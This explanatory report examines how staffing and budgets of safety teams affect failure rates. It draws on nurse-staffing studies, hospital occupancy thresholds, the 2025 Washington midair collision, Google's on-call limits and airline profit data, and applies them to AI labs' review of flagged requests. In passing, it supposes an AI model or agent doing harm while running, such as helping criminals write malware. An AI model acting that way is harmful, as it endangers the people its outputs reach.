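# How staffing and funding of AI safety engineering teams relate to reliability

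## What the question asks and how reliability is measured

AI safety engineering is the work of preventing, finding and containing harmful failures in artificial intelligence systems. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, employ safety staff to test models before release, build the filters and monitors that run alongside them, and investigate when something goes wrong. People disagree about who counts as safety staff, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing both safety work and product work.

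The question is how the size of this effort affects the number of failures. For example, would a lab's systems fail more often if it halved its safety staff, or less often if it doubled them, and by how much? Extra staff reduce failures only if the existing team had more work than it could do, and only as far as the lab acts on what they find. Hospitals, airlines, space agencies, factories and software firms have faced the same question for much longer than AI labs, and some have counted their failures carefully, so most of the measured evidence comes from them.

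### Reliability and failure rate

The trade publisher Reliabilityweb gives the usual engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that an item will do what it should, without failure, under stated conditions and for a stated period. A model that behaves well with patient testers has been shown to be reliable only under that condition, not with hostile users. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines R(t) as the probability that a unit survives beyond time t and F(t) as the probability that it has failed by then, so R(t) = 1 − F(t).

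The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened:

failure rate (λ) = failures ÷ exposure

If the failure rate λ stays constant, the probability of no failure over an amount of use t is R(t) = e^(−λt). Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, completes 50,000 tasks and does something harmful in 10 of them, a failure rate of one in 5,000. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has a probability of e^(−0.2), about 82 per cent, of seeing no harmful failure. With the same failure rate, a customer who gives it 10,000 tasks has a probability of e^(−2), about 14 per cent.

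NIST reserves "failure rate" for non-repairable parts and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for repairable systems. Idaho National Laboratory uses "failure rate" for both, and that broader sense suits AI services, which engineers patch continually.

Accident counts mislead without a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights or hours flown. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Flying clearly became safer, but the two counts don't show how much safer, because they leave out how many aircraft flew and for how long in each year. The choice of measure also matters. *Aviation Safety* (1988), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared airlines by accidents per departure, because most accidents happen around take-off and landing, and a rate per mile would have distorted the comparison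 with commuter airlines, which fly shorter routes. The same difficulty arises with an AI agent that works on a single task for a whole day, because measuring exposure by task counts one chance to do harm, while measuring it by hour counts many.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a failure. NIST leaves that decision to the engineer and the customer, and its methods treat a catastrophe the same way as a machine setting that has drifted out of tolerance. For AI labs, at least two kinds of failure need to be counted separately. In the first, the service stops working because the model is offline or returns errors. In the second, the system does harm while working. Uptime doesn't measure the second kind, because a model can help criminals write malware without ever going offline.

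Reducing service failures can conflict with reducing harmful ones. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a field study of US Navy aircraft carriers, found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Each halt is a service failure that may prevent a harmful one. The US Department of Transportation decided against making airlines publish their mechanical delays, partly because, an official told GAO, an airline judged on delays might take off with the fault unrepaired. An AI lab could similarly reduce outages but increase harm by keeping a system running with an unrepaired fault.

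### What counts as a resource

Resourcing means the people, money, time and computing power that an organisation gives to a piece of work. An organisation can cut one of these without cutting the others, though public argument tends to treat them as one thing or to use headcount as a measure of them all. The Navy once shortened a carrier's workup, the training period before deployment, by two weeks to save money, without reducing the crew. The crew then had to finish its training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. Rochlin and colleagues, who followed the ship, judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, though they did not measure an accident rate.

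Something similar happened in aircraft maintenance after the United States deregulated air fares and schedules in 1978. Airlines flew their aircraft more, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects them, found that tighter schedules left less time for maintenance. Computing power matters more to AI labs than to most of these industries. Testing a large model means running it many times on chips that the lab also wants for training new models and serving customers, so a safety team can have enough people and still have to wait for chips.

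Slack is a team's capacity above normal demand, held to absorb surges. It can be any of the four resources: a spare engineer, an unspent budget, a free week or idle chips. One strategy on the carriers was to run units below capacity so that if one failed, the others could take over its tasks without severe overload. Slack is hard to tell from waste in a quiet month, so it is an obvious target for cuts.

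### Why the link is hard to measure

The first obstacle to measuring reliability is that serious accidents are rare. Between 1977 and 1987, US airlines flying large aircraft had between 0.2 and 0.5 accidents per 100,000 departures. At those rates, an airline with 100,000 departures a year would average one accident every two to five years. GAO found no statistically significant differences in accident rates among similar airlines. The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data needed to show that it is reliable, which NIST calls the paradox of reliability analysis. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units observed, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail.

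A simple calculation shows how serious this problem is for a single lab. Suppose a lab has averaged one serious accident a year for long enough that nobody doubts the figure. It then halves its safety staff, and the true rate doubles to two a year. An observer will conclude that the rate has risen only after seeing enough accidents that the old rate would have produced at least that many less than 5% of the time. If accidents occur independently (a Poisson process), the observer's chances of detecting the increase are as follows.

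| Years after the cut | Accidents expected at the old rate | Accidents expected at the doubled rate | Accidents needed to rule out chance | Probability of seeing that many at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

After three years, the observer will more likely than not have missed that the lab became twice as dangerous. Improvement is even harder to detect. If the lab instead doubled its staff and halved its accident rate, only three years with no accidents would meet the same standard, and the improved lab would have about a 22 per cent chance of achieving that. Both calculations overstate the chance of detecting a change because they treat the old accident rate as known. In practice the observer has to estimate it, at a lab whose models and users will have changed several times in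 ten years.

Counting smaller events provides more data because they are more common, but the count depends on staffing, since someone has to notice and report each event. Reports of near mid-air collisions in the United States rose from 475 in 1983 to 857 in 1987. The FAA official in charge of the data told GAO that changes in reporting procedures were an important factor, as new follow-up rules led inspectors to file more reports from 1985. An AI lab that hires people to read its logs should expect the same effect. Its recorded incidents may double while actual incidents fall, and the recorded number may drop for a while if the lab dismisses those people.

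Organisations also assign more staff and money to more dangerous work. A hazardous plant might have twenty inspectors and four accidents a year, when it would have had eight without them, while a safer plant has two inspectors and one accident. Comparing the two would suggest that inspectors cause accidents, even though they halved the number at the hazardous plant. The economist Nancy Rose found a similar pattern in a 1987 study, which GAO cites. Airlines that spent more on maintenance per mile flown between 1955 and 1983 had a higher accident rate. GAO gives reasons to distrust this measure, since airlines differ in labour costs and accounting practices, and those with older fleets need to spend more. It is also possible that the extra maintenance did nothing.

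Trouble within an organisation can produce the opposite error. An organisation in difficulty may cut its safety budget and also fail more often, without the one having caused the other. The warning signs that the FAA identified for airlines include money problems, labour disputes, rapid turnover of key staff and managers who slight safety for the sake of marketing. Several of these are likely to turn up in the same airline in the same year. If accidents follow, the budget cut may have caused them, or the departures, or the management that brought about both. (Studies of airline profits and accidents, which face exactly this problem, had reached mixed results by 1988.)

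The best evidence on whether staffing affects reliability would come from a trial that assigned staff to organisations at random, but few organisations would agree to one, and there are too few leading AI labs to make one informative. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which something outside the organisation's control changes its staffing, such as a new law that sets a minimum or a funding formula with an arbitrary cut-off. Because the organisation's own troubles did not cause the staffing change, any later change in its failures is more likely to be an effect of staffing.

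Panel studies, which follow the same organisations over several years, are the next strongest evidence. They compare each organisation with its own past, which removes the effect of its permanent features, such as an old fleet or a difficult location. They cannot separate the effects of changes made together, as when a new chief executive cuts both staff and checks. Cross-sections, which compare different organisations at one moment, are weaker still. GAO reports one for 1979–85 in which the 20 largest US commuter airlines had 0.67 deaths per million boardings, the next 30 had 1.21, and the rest had 4.08. These figures alone cannot separate the effect of the larger airlines' greater resources from the effects of differences in aircraft, routes or pilots.

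Accident investigations are often the best evidence of how staffing affects reliability, but the weakest evidence of how large the effect is. Investigators can trace a missed warning to overloaded staff, but they rarely study overloaded staff who had no accident, so their findings don't show how often overload leads to one. Field studies such as the one on the carriers are useful and limited in similar ways.

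### Two theories of accidents

Because reliability is so hard to measure, much of the argument has been theoretical. In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with far fewer accidents than one would expect. Their main cases were air traffic control, an electricity grid and aircraft carriers. The organisational theorist Karl Weick and colleagues later described these organisations' habits of mind, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify.

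Resources matter in this theory. On the carriers, Rochlin and colleagues found constant training, several people checking each critical step, and officers and senior sailors who knew other jobs well enough to step into them. For example, crews had to set the four engines of the system that catches landing aircraft separately, by hand, for each landing, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listened in. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had recorded 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. The researchers estimated that serious uncorrected errors occurred about once per million settings across the whole fleet. Crews did not record the errors they corrected in time, so nobody can say how much the cross-checks contributed to this low error rate.

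The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, so it could not learn how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, adds that the researchers studied units that did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to.

The sociologist Charles Perrow is much more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984 and prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argues that a major accident is almost inevitable in the long run when a system has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that no operator can foresee all the consequences of an action, and tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because each adds complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of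 a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow's case against redundancy is his most useful point for questions of staffing. Two seals that each fail once in a hundred launches will fail together once in ten thousand only if their failures are independent. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) recount in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that on the space shuttle Challenger, the failure of the first O-ring seal led to the failure of the second, and the existence of a backup had made managers more willing to launch in the cold. When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A second team of reviewers with the same training, tools and deadline as the first is also vulnerable to this kind of failure.

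On the Berkeley view, a lab that doubles its safety staff should have fewer failures, provided it uses the new people for training, cross-checks and spare capacity. But on Perrow's view, the new people may add another layer that nobody fully understands if the system is complex and tightly coupled.

Neither theory has passed a clean test. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow's scheme puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, yet commercial aircraft crash very rarely and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular. The Berkeley cases don't refute him either, because air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, with aircraft kept far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues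 conclude that risk depends on the particular design, and that removing a hazard is usually more effective and cheaper than adding backups against it. If they are right, it matters whether safety staff arrive early enough to change the design or only in time to monitor it, which a headcount doesn't show.

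## Too few people for the work: queues, overload and missed problems

A shortage of people is easiest to see in monitoring, because the work arrives one item at a time and somebody has to look at each item. Suppose an AI lab runs an automated filter that flags users' requests for a person to review if they look like preparation for a cyberattack. The review team can review 10 flags a day and receives 8.5. Its utilisation, the work arriving divided by the work the team can complete in the same time, is 85 per cent.

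A queue forms even though the team has enough capacity on average. The team may receive 14 flags on one day and 4 on another, and reviewers can't use idle hours on Tuesday to clear flags that arrive on Thursday. The team would be 15 per cent too big if flags arrived at even intervals and each took equally long to review.

### How delay grows with utilisation

The simplest model of a queue treats the team as a single reviewer who takes flags one at a time. Flags arrive at random, at an average of a per day, and review times vary at random around an average that lets the team complete c per day. Let p(n) be the share of the time during which n flags are waiting or under review. The number rises from n to n + 1 at a rate of a × p(n) and falls back at a rate of c × p(n + 1). Over a long period it must fall as often as it rises, so the two rates are equal:

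a × p(n) = c × p(n + 1)

A queue of n + 1 flags is therefore a/c times as common as a queue of n, and a/c is the utilisation, ρ. Since the shares must add up to 1, p(n) = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number of flags in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ), or a/(c − a). Little's law, a general result about queues, says that this average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each flag spends in the system. Dividing by a gives:

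mean time in system = 1/(c − a)

If a team can review 10 flags a day and 8.5 arrive, a flag takes 1/(10 − 8.5), or 0.67 days on average. If the team can review only 9 a day, a flag takes 1/(9 − 8.5), or 2 days on average. Capacity falls by a tenth, but the margin between capacity and arrivals falls by two-thirds, and the average delay depends only on that margin. The table is based on 8.5 arrivals a day and assumes that reviewers take the oldest flag first.

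| Capacity (flags a day) | Utilisation | Mean time in system (days) | Average flags outstanding | Chance that a flag takes over two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 71% | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 77% | 0.40 | 3.4 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 85% | 0.67 | 5.7 | 5% |
| 9.5 | 89% | 1.0 | 8.5 | 14% |
| 9 | 94% | 2.0 | 17 | 37% |
| 8.6 | 99% | 10 | 85 | 82% |

Going from 12 to 11 adds about a tenth of a day, which nobody is likely to notice. A manager who makes several small cuts will therefore see little change at first, and can't reliably predict from those cuts what the next one will do. If capacity falls below the arrival rate, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows without limit. A team that can review 8 flags a day and receives 8.5 falls behind by half a flag a day on average, or 125 flags in a year of 250 working days.

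The same margin determines how fast a team recovers from a surge. If 20 extra flags arrive at once, a team that can review 10 a day clears them in about 13 days, because it can review 1.5 more flags a day than it normally receives. A team that can review 9 a day needs about 40 days, and another surge may well come before then.

Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity than large ones to keep delays equally short. If two teams that each receive 8.5 flags a day and can handle 10 merge into one, the combined team has spare capacity of 3 flags a day instead of 1.5. The average delay halves to a third of a day, while utilisation stays at 85 per cent. The merged team could lose 1.5 flags a day of capacity, and run at 92 per cent utilisation, before its delay rose to that of the separate teams.

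In real queues, flags often come in clusters, because one determined user can set off dozens, and this makes delays longer than the formula predicts. Sorting flags by urgency shortens the wait for serious ones and lengthens it for the rest, but only if someone can tell which are serious before reviewing them. Delay is only harmful if something gets worse in the meantime. A flag about an AI agent that is still running can't wait two days the way a flag about an already suspended account can.

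### What overloaded people do

The formula also assumes that reviewers work with the same speed and care however long the queue is. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) explains why this assumption fails in hospitals. Hospitals typically plan for average bed occupancy of 85 to 90 per cent, which leaves some room for a surge. As that room runs out, managers ask for overtime, bring in temporary staff and cancel planned admissions. Nurses and doctors work harder and longer, and give priority to the sickest patients. These measures protect the most critical care for a while. Once the measures are exhausted, staff begin to cut corners even with seriously ill patients. They also make more mistakes, because stress raises cortisol, which impairs memory and attention.

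Rushed reviews can hide a staff shortage. Suppose the team that can review 9 flags a day starts spending 18 per cent less time on each one. Its capacity rises to 11 a day, and the average delay falls from two days to 0.4. A manager who watches only the backlog will think the problem has gone away, though the reviewers are now more likely to miss something in each flag they close.

People under pressure also skip tasks altogether, and they tend to skip the ones that nobody will miss that day. Checks are likely to be among them, since most find nothing. Walter Sermeus, who directed a large European survey of nurses, told the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference* that one in four nurses reported not having had time to watch their patients properly. Skipping an hourly check usually has no consequences, unless the patient's condition was getting worse in that hour.

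The third habit, dismissing warnings, matters most for anyone who reviews flags. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on the engineers who respond when its services break, warns that frequent low-priority alerts cause fatigue, which leads people to give serious alerts less attention than they need. Its example is an alert that goes off for the fourth time in a week. If the first three came from a fault in someone else's system, the engineer will be tempted to assume that the fourth did too. Google's *On-Call*, a later chapter, describes an organisation that reported its on-call engineer received about a hundred alerts in a typical 24-hour shift. Staff ignored many of them, and the real problems were hard to spot among the rest. Ignoring any one of those alerts was probably a reasonable bet, so telling people to be more careful rarely fixes this.

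### Nurse staffing and deaths in hospital

Hospitals offer the best measurements of how workload affects the failure rate, because they treat many patients and record every death. *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) matched the records of 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over, from 300 hospitals, with a survey of 26,516 nurses. Each nurse reported how many patients and nurses had been on the ward during their last shift, and the hospital averages ranged from 3.4 to 17.9 patients per nurse. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of dying in hospital within 30 days of admission (odds ratio 1.068, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.031 to 1.106). Since 1.3 per cent of the patients died, this is roughly nine more deaths for every 10,000 patients.

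Aiken and colleagues also compared two hypothetical hospitals, one where nurses have six patients each and 60 per cent of nurses hold a bachelor's degree, and one where nurses have eight patients each and 30 per cent hold a degree. Mortality would be almost 30 per cent lower in the first. Education accounts for more of that difference than staffing does. Based on the study's odds ratios, going from eight patients to six lowers the odds of death by about 12 per cent, and raising the share of nurses with degrees from 30 to 60 per cent lowers them by about 20 per cent.

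The effect of staffing appears only after statistical adjustment. When Aiken and colleagues adjusted only for differences between countries, the odds ratio for an extra patient per nurse was 1.005, which is virtually no association. It rose to 1.068 when they also adjusted for how ill the patients were, what kind of hospital treated them and how well educated its nurses were. This may be because hospitals that treat sicker patients employ more nurses, which would hide the benefit of extra nurses in a crude comparison. The result therefore depends on the adjustment being right, and the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences between hospitals could have affected it.

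Other studies have had mixed results. The 2019 systematic review *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?* covers 16 studies of registered nurse staffing and deaths in hospital. Three found a significant association, eight did not, and five had mixed findings. Some studies may have missed an effect because their samples were too small. Kuntz and colleagues calculate that a study needs more than 85,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 5 to 5.5 per cent when 15 per cent of patients experience overload.

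The larger weakness of this literature is its study design. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of nurse staffing research, describes a 2014 review of 35 studies for NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England. The reviewers found strong evidence that lower staffing is associated with more deaths and falls, but almost all of the studies were cross-sectional and most compared whole hospitals. Hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment and more competent managers, which could explain some of the difference in outcomes.

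Studies within a hospital avoid much of this problem. According to Kuntz and colleagues, Needleman and colleagues examined 197,861 patient records from 43 units of one US medical centre in 2011 and found higher mortality where registered nurse staffing fell below the target. Differences between hospitals can't explain that result, because the study covered only one. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, followed individual patients over time and found that each day of below-average registered nurse staffing raised the hazard of death by 3 per cent. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, made a finer comparison still, between the hours nurses worked on each ward each day and the hours planned. Their model controls for everything about a ward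 that stays the same from day to day.

These designs are better evidence of causation than Aiken and colleagues' design, but they are not experiments. Influenza may fill a ward with sicker patients in the same week that it keeps nurses at home, which would make short staffing look deadlier than it is. If managers send spare nurses to the wards with the sickest patients, short staffing would look less deadly than it is. Studying nurses alone might also overestimate their effect by including that of other staff, so Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, studied several staff groups together in 138 hospital trusts between 2015 and 2019. Staff turnover is another possible confounder, since *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* links it to higher mortality in English hospitals.

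Laws that set a minimum number of nurses provide a natural experiment. In a 2021 *Lancet* paper, McHugh and colleagues studied the effects of such a law in Queensland, Australia. *The Effect of Nurse Staffing on Patient Outcomes in Acute Care Hospitals*, a study of Korean hospitals, notes, citing earlier research, that where legislation raised nurse staffing, patients had shorter stays, fewer readmissions and lower 30-day mortality. A fall in mortality after a law is persuasive only if similar hospitals not covered by the law improved less over the same years. Governments also tend to pass staffing laws alongside other reforms, which could account for some of the improvement.

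Newer work mostly finds the same link but doesn't settle whether low staffing causes the harm. *Nursing Work Environments and Patient Safety in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, collects studies that link low staffing to deaths, infections, falls and medication errors. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reports a much larger effect than the earlier studies. It covers 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia, where nurses were available for an average of 2.6 hours per patient per day and patients needed 4.5. Patients who received more than 90 per cent of the nursing time they needed had a 59 per cent lower risk of dying than the rest.

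That figure probably far overstates what extra nurses would achieve. The study divides the nursing hours available by the hours a patient needs. Sicker patients need more hours, so they count as less well covered even with the same number of nurses on the ward, and they are more likely to die in any case. The effects in the stronger studies are much smaller, such as the 3 per cent per short-staffed day that Griffiths and colleagues found.

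### The occupancy threshold

If overloaded staff can protect the most important care until their reserves run out, mortality should stay flat as a hospital fills up and then rise suddenly. Kuntz and colleagues tested this using 2004 and 2005 records of 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke, a heart attack or pneumonia. The researchers followed patients for their first seven days in hospital and recorded the highest occupancy each patient's department had reached since the patient was admitted.

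They estimated a threshold at 92.5 per cent occupancy, with a confidence interval of 88.9 to 96.0. Below it, occupancy had no significant effect on deaths. Above it, the estimated slope implies that lowering peak occupancy by one percentage point would prevent about 34 of the 757 deaths per 100,000 patient-days. About one patient in six experienced occupancy above the threshold, and in the model this accounts for one in seven of their deaths. That is only 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample, so a study comparing average mortality with average occupancy could easily have missed the effect.

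The design is stronger than a comparison of hospitals because it controls for each department's fixed features, the season, the day of the week and each patient's other illnesses. Kuntz and colleagues also corrected for early discharges. When a ward is full, doctors send the healthier patients home early, which leaves sicker patients behind and raises the death rate even if nobody's care has got worse. Two different statistical corrections put the threshold in almost the same place.

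The 92.5 per cent threshold can't be used as a rule elsewhere, because the researchers had no reliable count of the beds in use. They instead defined a department's capacity as the largest number of patients it held on any night in the period, and 92.5 per cent of that number may be more or less than 92.5 per cent of the beds. They also measured patient numbers, not staff numbers, so the study shows directly what happens when a department gets more work, but only indirectly what happens when it loses staff.

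Thresholds also seem to vary with size. A University of Basel study of 102 Swiss general hospitals found that smaller hospitals reach their limit much earlier, according to Medical Xpress' *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality, finds analysis* (2023). Queueing theory gives one reason to expect this, since five unexpected patients disrupt a department of 20 far more than a department of 200. It also suggests sharing capacity as a remedy. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that if nearby German hospitals had done this, they could have avoided 34 per cent of the deaths due to high occupancy without adding beds.

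The benefit of extra staff also depends on the threshold. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that expanding every department in their sample by 1 per cent would save about 22 lives a year and cost 30.4 million euros, or 1.37 million euros per life. Most of the new nurses and doctors would spend most days in departments below the threshold, where the model predicts almost no benefit. Bringing in extra staff only on days when a department is above the threshold would save as many lives for 43 per cent less money. This depends on finding qualified people at short notice, and hospitals are most likely to run short of them when other hospitals are busy too.

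### Combined positions in a control tower

Staff can be overloaded even when there are enough people in the building. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress the full analysis a few days before the board published its final report in February 2026. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes a controller who was directing airliners from the local control position and helicopters from the helicopter position at the same time.

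The controller was handling 10 aircraft when he began to feel "a little overwhelmed", 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He thought about asking for someone to take over the helicopters, but one of them left the area and he carried on. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft. He and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. He had told the helicopter crew about the airliner, and they said they could see it and would keep clear. He also meant to warn the airliner's crew about the helicopter, but never did because other tasks came first.

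An automatic alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller should have told both crews where the other aircraft was and which way to turn. Instead he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and told them to pass behind it. Asking took less mental effort than composing a full warning, Homendy explains, and people under heavy workload are less able to handle the unexpected. The alert may also have been less effective because such alerts were common at this airport and sounded the same whatever the danger. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026), who investigated the controllers' performance, raises the concern that controllers had become used to them.

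The tower had fewer controllers than its official target, but the NTSB concluded that enough were on duty that night and that a shortage did not cause the decision to combine the positions. The supervisor could have separated the positions but chose not to. He told investigators there had been only one helicopter at a time, although there were five on the controller's frequency shortly before the collision. He had been working for over four hours, more than two of them as supervisor, and the NTSB thought he had probably become less alert. Limits on time without a break applied to controllers but not supervisors.

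With a second controller, one person would have handled seven airplanes and the other five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate and that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a better warning in time. The "might" is fair, because some controllers preferred the combined position, which spared them coordinating with a colleague, and the NTSB counts the workload as only one of several causes. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of the helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft. It also lists, as a contributing factor, a volume of arrivals that regularly strained the tower's workforce and degraded safety over time.

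The relevant figure that evening was the number of aircraft per controller, which changed within minutes. A count of the staff on duty would have shown no problem. The tower had also stopped recording why it combined positions, because a June 2024 revision of its procedures removed the requirement. The NTSB has asked for a rule requiring the supervisor or controller in charge at every tower to log each such decision with a reason.

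### Limits on the workload of on-call engineers

Software companies face a similar problem with the engineers who respond to failures at any hour, and some set explicit limits on each person's workload. Google, whose limits are the best known, calls these employees site reliability engineers and allows them to spend at most half their time on operational work, meaning outages, alerts and routine requests. The rest goes to engineering projects that make the service more reliable or automate the routine work. On-call duty may take up at most a quarter of their time.

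Two engineers are on call at any moment, one as the main contact and one as a backup. If each may be on call for only one week in four, the team needs at least eight people. A team split between two sites needs at least six at each, and can hand the work over between time zones so that nobody has to work at night.

Google also limits each engineer to two incidents in a 12-hour shift. An incident takes about six hours on average, including the repair, the search for the cause and the written review, so an average of two per shift would mean 100 per cent utilisation. If incidents occurred at random, about a third of shifts would then have three or more, compared with about 8 per cent at an average of one. Google therefore wants most shifts to have no incidents. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* gives the same upper limit but regards fewer than one incident per shift as a waste of the engineer's time.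 The manager might have made the same argument about the review team with 15 per cent to spare.

The limit is meant to leave time for finding causes. Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that has a limit of two incidents per shift but has been receiving five. Its engineers stop each problem from getting worse but have no time to find out why it happened, so the same faults keep coming back. Some engineers then leave for quieter teams. Overload thus raises the rate at which incidents arrive and reduces the team's capacity to handle them, and the team can't recover by working harder.

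Too little work can also be a problem. Engineers who rarely deal with a live failure lose touch with the system and discover what they don't know only during an incident, so Google wants each of them to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing association, many services don't create enough work for the minimum team of eight engineers. One team therefore often covers several services, sometimes so different that being on call for all of them is a heavy mental load.

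Google presents these figures as a guideline based on its own experience. It does not compare outage rates between teams that stay within the limits and teams that exceed them, so the guideline doesn't show whether two incidents per shift is better than three. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, an engineer there, describes the incident limit as part of the company's culture and says it isn't necessarily right for everyone.

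## Budget pressure and failure rates

An organisation that runs short of money can become less safe without losing any staff. An airline can postpone an overhaul, shorten a training course, keep an old aircraft for another year or continue flying with a fault it meant to repair. Each saves money immediately and will probably do no harm on its own.

### From a tight budget to a failure

Factories spend part of their safety budget on equipment. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw, who talked to industrial safety practitioners, give the example of cables for hoisting loads. Synthetic fibre costs more than steel but recoils less when it snaps. A plant that puts off such purchases works with older and more dangerous equipment. Safety also takes time. Workers in training aren't producing anything, so the plant has to hire more people or pay overtime to keep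 up its output. Under a common rule called lockout-tagout, nobody may use a faulty machine until it is repaired, and managers who are behind on orders will want it running again.

Head office can cause these cuts without ordering them, by setting a cost target and letting the plant's managers decide where to save. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive over years and nobody can point to the accidents it prevented. Companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so a cut may not show up in the accounts. US investigators partly blamed cost-cutting for a 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas that killed 15 workers, because the company had decided not to replace a worn valve.

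Financial pressure can also change how an organisation operates the equipment it has. When fuel prices rise, airlines may adopt fuel-saving policies that leave very small emergency reserves. Stamolampros (2022) points out in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance* that a pilot who then needs a different route has fewer to choose from.

*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) describes a further reason for companies close to bankruptcy to take risks. Suppose an airline is worth $20 million to its shareholders. It can save $5 million by deferring maintenance, but this creates a 10 per cent chance of an uninsured accident costing $100 million. The expected cost of the accident is $10 million, twice the saving, so an airline worth $500 million would do the maintenance. But the poorer airline's shareholders can't lose more than the $20 million they own. If they defer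 the maintenance, they have a 90 per cent chance of owning $25 million and a 10 per cent chance of owning nothing, which averages $22.5 million, more than they have now.

Airlines that are short of money still have reasons not to cut spending on safety. Insurers charge risky airlines more, passengers avoid them, and pilots and cabin crew resist cuts that endanger their own lives. Failing airlines also tend to merge with others instead of closing, and a recent accident lowers the price a buyer will pay. Data are therefore needed to determine whether poorer airlines have more accidents.

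### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her measure of financial health was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. She used the previous year's margin, because an accident is expensive and would otherwise reduce the profits that were supposed to explain it. Her model treats accidents as random events whose average number depends on the number of flights and the characteristics of the airline:

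expected accidents = departures × e^(b₀ + b₁ × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of flights that are international, and the year. She estimated b₁ at −0.97, so an airline whose margin was one percentage point higher had about 1 per cent fewer accidents the following year. A margin 7.6 points higher, which is a typical difference, went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

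The effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. Permanently better managers, who both make money and run safer airlines, therefore can't fully explain the link.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines. The table shows what Rose's estimates imply for an airline whose margin falls 10 percentage points below its own average.

| Departures a year | Airlines in the accident data | Change in accidents (1957–86) | Change in reported incidents (1981–86) |
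|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | +32% | +52% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | +20% | +31% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | +7% (not significant) | −7% |

Incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, were almost 30 times as common as accidents. The accident data are too sparse to show that small and large airlines differ, but the incident data do show it. Rose suggests that a bad year had less effect on the largest airlines' safety spending because they could borrow more easily or because the FAA watched them more closely.

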